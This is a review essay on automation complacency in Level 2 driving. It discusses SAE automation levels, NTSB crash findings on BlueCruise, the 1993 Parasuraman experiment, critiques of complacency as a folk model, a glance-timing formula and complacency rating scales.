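# Can automation complacency be detected before a failure? Predictors of monitoring lapses in partially automated driving

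## Partial automation, the monitoring task and the meaning of complacency

Partial driving automation, also called Level 2, both steers a car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The driver has to watch the road and the system, and take over at once when the system misses something. Many drivers come to watch less closely than this requires. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and much of what they know about it comes from aviation, where pilots supervised autopilots long before motorists had anything similar. In cars, it usually comes to light only after a crash. Researchers have therefore looked for measures of a driver's character, trust or behaviour that could reveal poor monitoring early enough to act on it.

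### What a Level 2 system leaves to the driver

The levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineers' body SAE International. US regulators have adopted its scale, which runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both. The levels depend on the role that the design assigns to the human, which may differ a good deal from what the human does. SAE says that someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". In a chart for the public in SAE Update (2022), SAE likewise tells people using these features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

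The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, summarizes Level 2 automation as "You Drive, You Monitor". A Level 3 system handles the driving and prompts the person to take over when it can no longer cope, but a Level 2 driver cannot count on a prompt. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that one of NHTSA's investigations of Tesla began with crashes in fog and similar conditions, where the car did not warn its driver to take over. Tesla had sold the feature under investigation as Full Self-Driving. Experts and regulators complained that the name misled buyers, who must watch the road throughout, and the company now calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

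How much the driver has to cover depends on the limits of the particular system, which can be surprising. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, examines two crashes in which cars with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles. BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving.

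Ford chose this deliberately because at long range the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and could in principle still brake, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current versions to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. The owner's manual has general warnings about the cruise control but does not mention the 65 mph threshold. So on a fast road the driver may have to spot and avoid a stopped car without help from either system, and quite possibly does not know this.

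The problem is not limited to Ford. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai and its driver-assistance software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The pattern is familiar, although an investigation is not a finding of fault.

Supervising such a system is now common. The NTSB cites a survey of 2023 models from nine large manufacturers, not including Tesla, in which 54% of vehicles had lane centring. Cars with lane centring also have adaptive cruise control, and the two together make a Level 2 system. It is doubtful that these systems make driving safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking,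 and found that the Level 2 cars did not have a lower crash rate. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems, but it suggests that drivers have so far gained mostly convenience in return for the work of monitoring.

### Why a rare failure is hard to watch for

People are poor at noticing things they do not expect, even obvious things. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. In one, half of the clips contained a hazard, and viewers could reach 80% accuracy after seeing between a quarter and half a second of footage. In the other, only 1% of the scenes did, and viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. The studies had different designs, so the gap between these figures does not isolate the effect of rarity, and 57% is certainly not the rate at which drivers miss stopped cars. But expectation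 probably played a large part in misses on that scale.

People also get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews decades of work on it, and several of the studies it cites indicate that nobody can sustain this kind of attention efficiently for hours. Mind-wandering, or thought unrelated to the task, may be part of the reason. Estimates of the share of time people spend mind-wandering range from 24% to 60%. It increases when a task is monotonous, easy, familiar or long, and a motorway commute with a Level 2 system engaged is all four.

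Automation itself seems to increase mind wandering. In one simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots flew the approach to an airport while the experimenters asked at set moments what was on their minds. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they had no task to perform with the system. They could have used the attention that automation freed to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters.

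Even a diligent driver learns what to expect from a system by using it, and nearly all of that experience is of the system working. Gouraud and colleagues note that operators of equipment that fails once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance that it will fail at all. Improving a Level 2 system therefore makes failures rarer but probably makes each remaining failure harder for the driver to catch. It is hard to determine which effect is larger because the crash data are patchy. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database of Level 2 crashes likely does not reflect their full extent.

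A driver who notices a problem still needs time to respond. *Perception-response time* is the time from when a person could first perceive a situation to when they start to respond. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on the limits of human supervision, it is a fraction of a second in the best case but can easily be tens of seconds in a complex situation that calls for thought. At 70 mph a car covers about 100 feet every second, so a driver who looks up only when something already feels wrong may not have enough distance left to respond.

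### What counts as complacency

Early definitions described complacency as a state of mind. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and others, defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the aviation research, quotes this wording. The definition is a poor basis for measurement because an investigator cannot observe self-satisfaction and has to infer it from what the pilot failed to do.

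Later definitions concern attention. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, restate three features on which most of them agree:

- a human operator monitors an automated system;
- the operator monitors it less often than some norm requires;
- the poor monitoring leads to a failure of performance, such as a missed fault or a late response.

The second feature is demanding because someone has to set the norm. For a BlueCruise driver above 65 mph, the norm is arguably to look ahead often enough to recognise a stopped car and brake for it. This standard comes from the system's known limits and would differ for a car with different limits. The third feature is contested because it builds the outcome into the definition, which Merritt and colleagues call "somewhat circular". A definition that depends on the outcome also can't be used to warn of it.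 Without the third feature, automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its known limits require, whether or not a failure follows. A *monitoring lapse* is narrower. It is a period in which the driver could not have noticed and responded to a hazard or system failure in time. A complacent driver may have many lapses in a week without becoming aware of any of them.

Several other conditions look much like complacency from outside the car. Distraction is attention to something other than driving, for whatever reason, and it can occur without automation. A driver who is steering by hand and looks down at a ringing phone is distracted but not complacent. If the same driver answers email on the motorway because the car has managed that stretch perfectly for a month, the driver is both distracted and complacent. The NTSB reasons in this way about the two BlueCruise crashes,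 where it describes the drivers' distraction as "stemming from overreliance".

Fatigue is a loss of the ability to pay attention. A nurse driving home after a night shift may be trying hard to watch the road while her eyes keep closing, whether or not she trusts the car. Automation bias means following wrong advice from a machine, as when a driver follows navigation instructions the wrong way into a one-way street. Deliberate misuse means knowing the rule and getting round it, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers a hand. Complacency requires no such intention, and a complacent driver may sincerely believe that he is supervising the car.

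Official documents use these terms more loosely. The NTSB's definition of overreliance covers both poor monitoring and use of a system in conditions it was not built for, and the agency adds that people sometimes call it misuse or automation bias. A count of "overreliance" cases across crash reports therefore probably combines several things. The aviation data have a similar problem. Gawron reports that when two researchers sorted 143 incident reports from 1986 to 1992, failure to monitor was the leading error, but the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Overreliance on automation was a separate category.

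Some crashes reported as involving automation fit none of these categories. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reported that investigators concluded he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed.

These distinctions matter for prediction because each condition produces different signs. A camera that measures eyelid closure may work well for the nurse but will miss the man with the email. A questionnaire about trust in machines might identify him, but not her.

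### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation causes this kind of inattention. Forty non-pilots each completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. They did two tasks by hand, keeping a drifting marker on its target (the tracking task) and managing the fuel supply. An automated routine detected malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those.

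The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. In some conditions reliability stayed constant, either low or high. In others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants were substantially worse at catching the missed malfunctions when reliability was constant than when it varied. People who did the monitoring task by hand detected more than 70% of malfunctions, according to Gouraud and colleagues, and detection fell well below that when the task was automated and participants did the other two tasks.

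The effect disappeared when people did the monitoring without also tracking or managing fuel. Detection was very efficient, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

This second result changes the meaning of the first, because if constant automation simply lulled people, it should have done so whether or not they had other work. Merritt and colleagues follow later reviewers in interpreting complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual tasks that compete with it. They add that this shift may be rational when the automation is very reliable, since attention is better spent on the other tasks until the automation makes a mistake.

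The laboratory task differs from driving in two ways. Failures in the laboratory came within half-hour sessions, whereas a driver may go for months without one. People detect rare signals less well than frequent ones, so monitoring should be harder on the road. The difference in competing tasks complicates the comparison more. Parasuraman and colleagues gave their participants two manual tasks alongside the monitoring, while a Level 2 system takes over steering and speed and leaves the driver only to watch. In principle, this matches the laboratory condition in which people had only to monitor and did so very well.

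Two explanations could reconcile that with how drivers behave. Drivers may supply the missing task themselves, with a phone or a navigation screen, in which case the 1993 result applies almost directly. Alternatively, 30 minutes in a laboratory may be too short and too unusual for boredom to take effect, and drivers with nothing to do will let their minds wander even without a phone. The simulator study of pilots favours the second explanation. The two explanations call for different predictors, because a camera can detect phone use but not daydreaming.

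### Three horizons of prediction

A *predictor* is a measurement taken before a failure and meant to show who will miss it, or when. The time between the measurement and the failure can vary widely.

The earliest time to predict complacency is before a person has ever driven the car. At that point, an examiner could measure only the person's traits. The main candidate is *complacency potential*, a supposed lasting tendency to monitor automation too little, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. If the questionnaire predicted monitoring lapses, an employer could use it to choose drivers, or a dealer could use it to decide which buyers need more instruction.

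Other predictors, trust and habit, become measurable over weeks of use. Trust here means the belief that the system will do its job where a failure would matter. A new owner who watches every bend in the first week may hardly glance up in the eighth. A driver has neither trust nor habit with that particular car on the day of purchase, so researchers would have to measure the same driver repeatedly.

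Over the shortest horizon, seconds or minutes, the candidate predictors are behaviour, such as looks away from the road, and signals from the body. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that markers of mind-wandering could help to detect when an operator is no longer following what an automated system is doing. One marker is an increase in alpha waves, a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, at the back of the head. Driver monitoring systems, the cameras and software that many cars already have, also work on this timescale. Ford's system classes looking away from the road for more than five seconds continuously as distraction, and issues an alert.

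An early warning leaves plenty of time to act but doesn't account for the circumstances of a particular drive, such as the traffic or a text message. A last-moment warning can reflect much more of the situation but may leave only a second or two to respond. Accurate prediction at one of these time ranges is weak evidence of accuracy at another. For example, a questionnaire could correctly rank a thousand drivers by their average attentiveness without helping to identify the minute in which any one of them looks away.

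### How to score a predictor

Studies of traits usually report a *correlation*, a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two measurements follow a straight-line relationship across a group. Zero means there is no such relationship. At −1 or +1, one measurement gives the other exactly, and a minus sign means that one goes down as the other goes up. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation, and then how often they would check on it in various imagined situations. The attitude score had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency in those situations. Squaring it gives about 0.18, so the attitudes account for roughly 18% of the differences between people in the imagined behaviour. That is respectable for a short questionnaire, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained, and it does not cover behaviour in real driving.

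Two other numbers are more useful for an alarm or any other test that sorts cases into "lapse" and "no lapse". *Sensitivity* is the share of real lapses that the test catches. If a driver has ten lapses in a month and the camera flags eight of them, its sensitivity is 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of lapse-free cases that the test flags, which is different from the share of alarms that are false. If the same driver is attentive for 200 separate minutes and the camera issues an alert in ten of them, the false-alarm rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

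Neither number means much without the other. A camera that sounds an alert continuously has perfect sensitivity, but its false alarms will soon lead the owner to cover it. Making a test stricter or more lenient generally moves both numbers in the same direction, so the designer of a driver monitoring system has to choose whether to tolerate more missed lapses or more false alarms. Ford faced the same choice in detecting stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, it accepted missed detections to avoid braking for overpasses.

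### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers disagree about what complacency is. The most sceptical view is that there may be nothing to detect, because investigators apply the label to a driver only after a failure. Those who think complacency is real disagree about its cause. Some consider it a personal tendency that a questionnaire could identify in advance. Others think that almost any driver learns it by using a system that works, or that competing tasks and long hours produce it in any driver. A more practical view is that the cause matters less than the fact that a lapse shows in the driver's behaviour as it develops.

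These views can all be partly right, but they make different predictions. If the trait view is correct, the same people should monitor badly in different cars and on different days. If drivers learn complacency, careful beginners should monitor less well as they use the system without incident. The workload view implies that monitoring should recover when the competing task goes away, as it did in 1993. Whether a lapse can be caught as it happens depends on whether drivers who look at the road are also paying attention to it.

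## The objection that complacency is only named after a failure

Sceptics object that investigators infer complacency from the same failure they use it to explain. When a driver misses a stopped car, the investigator attributes the miss to complacency, but the evidence that the driver was complacent is the miss itself. This explanation adds nothing to a description of the event, and it could not have predicted the crash because the evidence for it did not exist until the crash happened.

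*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that the NTSB named automation complacency as one of the major factors after a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. The NTSB also began recommending that manufacturers of automated vehicles monitor drivers for attentiveness. That advice makes sense only if poor monitoring can be detected before a failure, and a finding based on the crash alone could not establish that.

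Laboratory researchers have often reasoned in the same way. Merritt and colleagues note that many of them measured complacency as a failure to detect an automation error, or as an unacceptably slow response to one. Participants in such a study count as complacent because they missed something, so the study cannot also show that complacency makes people miss things. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a similar usage, in which complacency is used to explain why people miss more failures when automation becomes more reliable, but this only names the 1993 result without explaining it.

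A railway incident shows how much the label can depend on hindsight. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance on whether the concept is useful to investigators, describes a near miss close to Doncaster in May 2015. A team of track workers was walking along a line while trains were running. They had made the same walk earlier, also with trains running, and nothing had happened. After the near miss, all of them agreed that complacency was a factor. The earlier walk was presumably just as dangerous, but nobody would have called it complacent if the near miss had not followed.

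Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed track-worker accidents and incidents back to 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. But these are all cases in which something went wrong. Unless we know how often equally familiar crews work the same way without incident, we can't tell whether familiarity raises the risk or is just normal among experienced track workers.

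Still, a supervisor could have seen the first walk, compared it with a standard for safe working and acted before the second. The objection defeats a diagnosis based on the outcome, but it is much weaker against one based on conduct, provided that someone can say what the conduct should have been.

### Missing a failure while monitoring well

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the objection more precise in 2000 by asking how often a good operator would check each instrument. An operator with several instruments has to divide their time among them. How often they should check each one depends on how often it fails, how quickly a failure does harm, and how serious the consequences of missing one would be. For a very reliable device, the best rate may be low. An operator who checks at that rate will still miss some failures, even though they are doing the job properly.

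Suppose the best rate is one quick check a minute, and a fault stays visible for 20 seconds. An operator who checks at that rate catches only the faults showing at the moment of a check, which is about a third of them. By Moray and Inagaki's argument, this operator is not complacent. Complacency would mean checking less often than once a minute, which an investigator can establish only from a record of the checks. An operator who checks every five minutes is complacent even if they happen to catch the only fault of the year.

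They also objected to the blame that the word implies. Aerossurance quotes them as writing that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when it "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". BlueCruise is arguably an example, because an owner can hardly work out how often to look for stopped cars if the manual leaves out the 65 mph threshold. The objection matters in practice because investigators and courts already use the word against individual drivers.

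The best rate of monitoring is harder to work out than it sounds. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled ideal monitoring in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This counts against the idea that a reliable machine should be checked less often, at least in that simulation.

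Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier research. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. The researchers considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency, which one would expect to grow as people got used to a system that worked. A count of missed failures would not have revealed either pattern.

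Driving raises a further difficulty, because the optimal rate of monitoring depends on whose risks and interests are counted. A driver who weighs only his own risk against the value of getting through his email might conclude, after years without a failure, that one look every half minute is about right. That calculation omits the risk to other people, such as those in a stopped car ahead, and can excuse behaviour that is incompatible with the role of a Level 2 driver. It is safer to base the norm on how quickly a driver must respond to a hazard, and to exclude the driver's other interests.

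### Complacency as a folk model

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader criticism in *Human factors and folk models*, with complacency as their main example. A folk model is, roughly, an everyday explanation that attributes behaviour to a state of mind nobody has observed. Dekker and Hollnagel argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable specifics.

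Some definitions of complacency rely on related terms, such as vigilance and overtrust, without specifying anything that a camera or stopwatch could record. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* mentions an interpretation of vigilance as the lack of complacency, while in NASA's older definition complacency leads to a lack of vigilance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls complacency a form of overtrust and adds that complacent users may use a system in a context it was not designed for.

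Dekker and Hollnagel also consider folk models unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. Earl Wiener, an aviation psychologist who asked as early as 1981 whether the term was useful, unintentionally illustrated the problem. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, he wrote that complacency "is caused by the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience, training and knowledge. If novices crash because they lack experience and veterans crash because they have it, experience can be used to explain any crash.

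People also apply folk models to situations they were never meant to cover. Aerossurance's examples of complacency include a pilot's miscalculation of an airliner's take-off performance, a police helicopter flight that continued into worsening conditions, and a soldier's death while parachuting. The monitoring of automation does not seem to have been the problem in any of these cases.

Twenty years later, de Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, repeated the complaint, citing Dekker and Hollnagel along with a newer critique by Liu. They list complacency among the terms that lack internal consistency and predict little. They accept that researchers can measure whether an operator understands what is going on, but object to treating the score as evidence of an underlying psychological entity.

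De Winter and Eisma add that field research has contradicted the gloomier predictions. They cite a 2019 study by Fridman and colleagues in which drivers remained "functionally vigilant", responding effectively to challenging situations. This is evidence against confident claims that automation inevitably makes drivers inattentive, so it also weakens the charge that nothing could falsify them. Such claims can be tested if someone specifies beforehand what would count as inattentive driving.

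Dekker and Hollnagel propose paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. A definition of complacency based on the system's known limits largely follows this proposal, because it does not refer to what the driver feels.

A driver's mental state may still matter when deciding how to respond. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance summarizes, would drop the label "complacency" and ask whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they tolerated it. A BlueCruise driver who has never heard of the 65 mph threshold does not perceive the risk. Another driver may know about it and look down anyway. Explaining the system might help the first driver but probably not the second. But both could look away from the road in exactly the same way, so the distinction does little to help with detection.

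### The reply from research on attention

Raja Parasuraman, who led the 1993 experiment, answered the critics in a 2010 review with Dietrich Manzey. Merritt and colleagues adopted Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which attention shifts from the automated task to competing manual ones. In the model that the *Survey of Human Models* describes, complacency changes as the operator interacts with the automation. It affects where attention goes, and this "may or may not" lead to errors.

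That wording removes the circularity, because it allows complacency to be present on a drive in which nothing fails. The reply isn't entirely consistent, since the working definition that accompanies the model still requires an observable decline in performance.

The evidence for the reply comes largely from eye tracking. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which operators who missed automation errors looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process than operators who caught them. Two other studies had similar results. Misses are therefore associated with something researchers can measure separately. But this study grouped people by what they missed and then compared where they looked, whereas a predictor must classify people by how much they look at the automated process, before anyone knows who will miss a failure. Even if everyone who misses a failure has been looking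 too little, most people who look too little may never encounter one.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* accepts that complacency occurs, but acknowledges that strong psychological theory had not accompanied the empirical knowledge of when it does. It offers a computational model of human performance to help fill the gap. The lack of theory is a serious weakness for explaining complacency, but less so for a warning system, which could work from a dependable link between drivers' gaze and what they miss even if nobody fully understood that link.

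### A norm that needs no failure

A simple calculation shows how to judge monitoring without waiting for a crash. Suppose that the driver must respond to a hazard within *w* seconds of its appearance, and needs *r* seconds to react after looking up. That leaves *w* − *r* seconds to spare. Suppose also that the driver looks away from the road for *d* seconds at a time. If a hazard appears when no more than *w* − *r* seconds of the look away remain, the driver looks up in time. If it appears earlier in the look, the driver responds too late. For hazards that appear at a random moment of a look away, the share missed is

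(*d* − (*w* − *r*)) / *d*

or zero if this is negative. With *w* = 5 and *r* = 2, the driver has three seconds to spare. During a six-second look away, a hazard that appears in the first three seconds goes unanswered and one that appears in the last three does not, so the driver misses half. Looks of three seconds miss none. Looks of four seconds miss a quarter, and looks of ten seconds miss 70%.

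These shares cover only the hazards that appear while the driver is looking away. In this model, a driver who alternates six seconds looking away with six seconds watching the road looks away 50% of the time and misses a quarter of all hazards. A driver who alternates three seconds looking away with one second watching the road looks away 75% of the time but misses none. The total time spent looking away is therefore a poor predictor of missed hazards on its own.

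The average length of a look can be just as misleading. If a driver looks away nine times for two seconds and once for twelve, the average is three seconds, for which the formula gives no misses. But the long look includes nine seconds in which a new hazard would go unanswered. The driver looks away for 30 seconds in total, and so misses 30% of the hazards that appear during that time.

The result depends heavily on *w*, which varies with the car, the speed and the road. At 70 mph, a stopped car that comes into view 500 feet ahead is about five seconds away. Braking takes up some of that time, so *w* is well under five seconds. De Winter and Eisma note that simulator studies of Level 3 cars typically give drivers 5 to 7 seconds to respond to a takeover request. A Level 2 driver may have about one second. If *w* is 1 and *r* is 0.7, a driver who looks away for two seconds misses 85% of the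 hazards that appear in that time.

If *r* is longer than *w*, the driver is too late even with his eyes on the road, unless he anticipates the hazard. The formula then gives more than 100%, which means that the driver misses every hazard. No amount of monitoring could have prevented such a miss, so calling the driver complacent would be the mistake that Moray and Inagaki described.

The formula does not include the system's reliability. A more reliable car leaves the driver fewer hazards to deal with, so a long look away may be less likely to end badly on any given day. But with the same pattern of looks and the same deadlines, the driver still misses the same share of the hazards that remain.

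### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that a driver who looks back at the road always notices what is there. If he looks away for three seconds, glances up for one second without registering anything and looks away for another three, he has in effect looked away for seven seconds. With three seconds to spare, he misses 57% of the hazards that appear in that time, although a record of his eye movements would show only harmless three-second looks away. This worry is realistic, since Merritt and colleagues cite two experiments that tried to eliminate complacency by placing the automated task at the centre of the screen, and failed.

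Hazards also differ in urgency. Suppose half of them allow five seconds and half allow three, and the driver still needs two seconds to react. During a three-second look away, the driver would miss none of the slower hazards but two-thirds of the faster ones, or a third of the total. Reaction time varies too, and a driver who has been thinking about something else may need longer to understand the scene than one who has only glanced at the mirror.

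Drivers also do not look away at random. Many wait for an empty, straight stretch of road, so the formula probably overstates their danger. It may understate the danger if drivers relax in slow traffic where queues tend to form.

To show that they detected complacency in advance, researchers therefore need more than footage of drivers looking down. They have to base the deadlines on the known limits of the particular system, record the timing of each look, and test whether the driver noticed what was on the road. They also have to decide which pattern counts as too little monitoring before seeing who misses anything.

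The researcher then needs outcomes for all the drivers, including those who seemed to monitor adequately and those who had no trouble. Real failures are too rare for most studies, so the researcher will probably have to stage them on a test track or in a simulator. Their timing should not depend on where the driver is looking, since a hazard that appears only when he looks down would make almost anyone seem complacent. If the drivers picked out in advance miss more of the staged failures than the others, the measure has predicted something. If they do not, the researcher should give up the measure rather than decide afterwards that the others must have been complacent too.

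## The view that some people are prone to complacency

People who use the same machine don't all rely on it to the same degree. In one experiment that Gawron describes, pilots could leave a simple sorting task to an automated aid, which failed for part of the session. A third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure. They presumably differed from the rest in some way, and if that difference is lasting, an examiner could look for it before a person used a Level 2 car. A lasting difference would also explain any driver who looks away from the road in the first week, before using the car could have formed the habit.

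But behaviour on one afternoon is weak evidence of a trait. Some pilots may not have noticed the failure, and a different third might carry on the next day. The trait view needs the same people to monitor poorly each time, and a measure that identifies them before they miss anything. Researchers have put much more work into developing the measure than into checking it against missed failures.

### The 1993 rating scale

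Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, introduced the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which most later research on the supposed trait has used. They distinguished complacent behaviour from the potential for it, arguing that overconfidence in automation may lead to poor monitoring only when combined with another condition, such as heavy workload, fatigue or unfamiliar equipment. Their example is a pilot who skips items on a take-off checklist for years without trouble, until one of the skipped items matters. This is an odd example of a trait, because the pilot learned the attitude from uneventful flights. A high score on the scale could reflect either a lasting disposition or an attitude learned in this way.

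Singh and colleagues drew up 100 statements about automation, using incident reports, existing questionnaires about computers, and conversations with engineers and psychologists. Four knowledgeable readers picked 20 of them, including four fillers used only to check whether people were answering carefully. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5, so the 16 that count give a total between 16 and 80. The first respondents were 139 undergraduates at the Catholic University of America, with an average age of 20. Their scores averaged about 58 and ranged from 40 to 75.

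The researchers then used factor analysis, which identifies items that people tend to answer alike, and found five groups of items. They interpreted one group as a general attitude to automation and the other four as components of complacency, which they named confidence, reliance, trust and safety. The confidence items are about technologies such as medical scanners and automatic landing systems. One reliance item is about cash machines, one trust item compares library card catalogues with computer searches, and one safety item is about programming a video recorder. Only one item involves cruise control, and it describes a driver who has set it below the speed limit but still worries when passing a police radar trap.

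Very little of this concerns monitoring. Someone who believes, mostly correctly, that CT scans are reliable may still watch a Level 2 car closely.

The attitudes seem to last. When 44 of the students answered again three months later, the stability coefficient was 0.87, close to the maximum of 1. The other statistics are more doubtful. Singh and colleagues reported an internal consistency of 0.90, which means that answers to the items were very closely related. But their strongest factor accounted for only 19% of the variation in 16 items, and by the usual formula this limits internal consistency to about 0.72.

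Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people the 12 items they could obtain from Singh and colleagues' complacency scale, and found an internal consistency of 0.74. For the separate groups of items, internal consistency was 0.39 for reliance (Singh and colleagues had reported 0.85), 0.38 for trust (0.89) and 0.34 for safety (0.95). These values are too low for any practical use. Merritt and colleagues' data fit neither the four-factor structure nor a single overall score. They suggest that the original sample was too small for a stable result, and that items about obsolete technology now add noise.

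It is not clear that updating the items would help. In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Radley gave updated items to 99 students and expected heavy users of technology to give more complacent answers. For the most part they did not, and Radley did not measure monitoring, so the answers could not be compared with it.

### Scores and missed failures

Singh and colleagues left it to later research to test whether people with high scores miss more malfunctions. Singh (1993) gave a first answer the same year in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, using 24 non-pilots who did the same three flight tasks that Parasuraman and colleagues had used. Among people with high complacency scores, those with higher scores tended to catch a smaller share of the malfunctions that the automation missed (a correlation of −0.42).

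The result reflects measured behaviour, but it is fragile and applies only to the high scorers. If they made up half of the group, the correlation rests on 12 people and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to +0.20, which is compatible with a very strong relationship or with none. Singh also measured extraversion, which had no relationship with monitoring, and energetic arousal, or how lively a person felt. When the automation's reliability was constant, livelier people detected more failures at first. Singh described the links with complacency potential and arousal as "modest", which seems fair.

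A larger experiment followed at Old Dominion University. DeVries (2001), in the master's thesis *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, concluded that personality influences who succumbs to complacency. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, published by NASA, gives more detailed results from what appears to be the same experiment. Forty students completed the 1993 complacency scale and two other questionnaires, one on boredom proneness and one on everyday cognitive failures, such as not noticing a road sign. The researchers divided the students into high and low scorers on the complacency scale and gave each student automation with either constant or variable reliability.

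Three of the four groups detected failures about equally well. The fourth group, high scorers with constantly reliable automation, did significantly worse. The published statistics imply that this combination of person and situation explains roughly a quarter of the variation in detection left after accounting for each separately. That is a large effect for a personality measure, but the study had 40 people in four groups, so the effect depends on about ten of them.

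This is probably the best evidence for the trait view, and it fits Singh and colleagues' prediction that the attitude matters only under unfavorable conditions. Driving a Level 2 car is also closer to those conditions than to the alternative, because a car that works one day usually works the next.

The students' other results make it less clear what the scale measured. If complacency is a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones, complacent people should do the manual tasks at least as well as everyone else. But the high scorers' tracking error was nearly double that of the low scorers (30.2 against 16.0), and they rated their workload higher. They look more like people who were struggling with every task than people who trusted the automation and turned their attention elsewhere.

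Gawron reports that scores on complacency questionnaires correlated at 0.71 with everyday cognitive failures and at 0.60 with boredom proneness. The first correlation means that the complacency scale shared about half its variance with a measure of absent-mindedness. Such a scale might still predict which drivers miss automation failures, but it would probably predict poor manual driving too, so keeping high scorers out of Level 2 cars might not make them safer.

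Merritt and colleagues say that several other studies found correlations between the 1993 scale and task performance or error detection, though many studies using the scale had small samples.

### The revised scale

Merritt and colleagues concluded that the field needed a new questionnaire, based on the idea that complacency means withdrawing attention from automation when there is other work to do. They wrote ten statements that name no particular technology and tested them on the same 475 people, who took part online for 50 cents each. Factor analysis of half the sample divided the statements into two groups, and analysis of the other half confirmed the division. The table paraphrases all ten statements. A higher score means a more complacent attitude. Two statements are reverse-scored, so a low score on them means agreement.

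| Subscale | Statement, in paraphrase | Mean score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alleviating workload | With a lot to do, handing a task to automation is sensible | 4.02 |
| Alleviating workload | In a busy life, I would leave some tasks to an automated system | 4.09 |
| Alleviating workload | People should use automation to lighten their work | 4.22 |
| Alleviating workload | If automation can help with one thing, I should concentrate on my other tasks | 4.02 |
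| Alleviating workload | Interruptions bother me less when automation covers part of the work | 3.82 |
| Monitoring | I should watch how an automated aid performs even if it can help me (reversed) | 1.99 |
| Monitoring | Monitoring an automated system all the time is a waste | 2.82 |
| Monitoring | I tend to check automation closely for mistakes even when busy (reversed) | 2.75 |
| Monitoring | Automation that is running does not usually need much attention | 3.05 |
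| Monitoring | Close watching of automation takes time from better things | 3.44 |

Most respondents agreed that they should pay attention to an automated aid. They were divided on whether this is usually necessary, and on average they leaned towards agreeing that it takes time away from better things. If drivers think the same way, reminding them to pay attention may not achieve much, because they already accept that they should.

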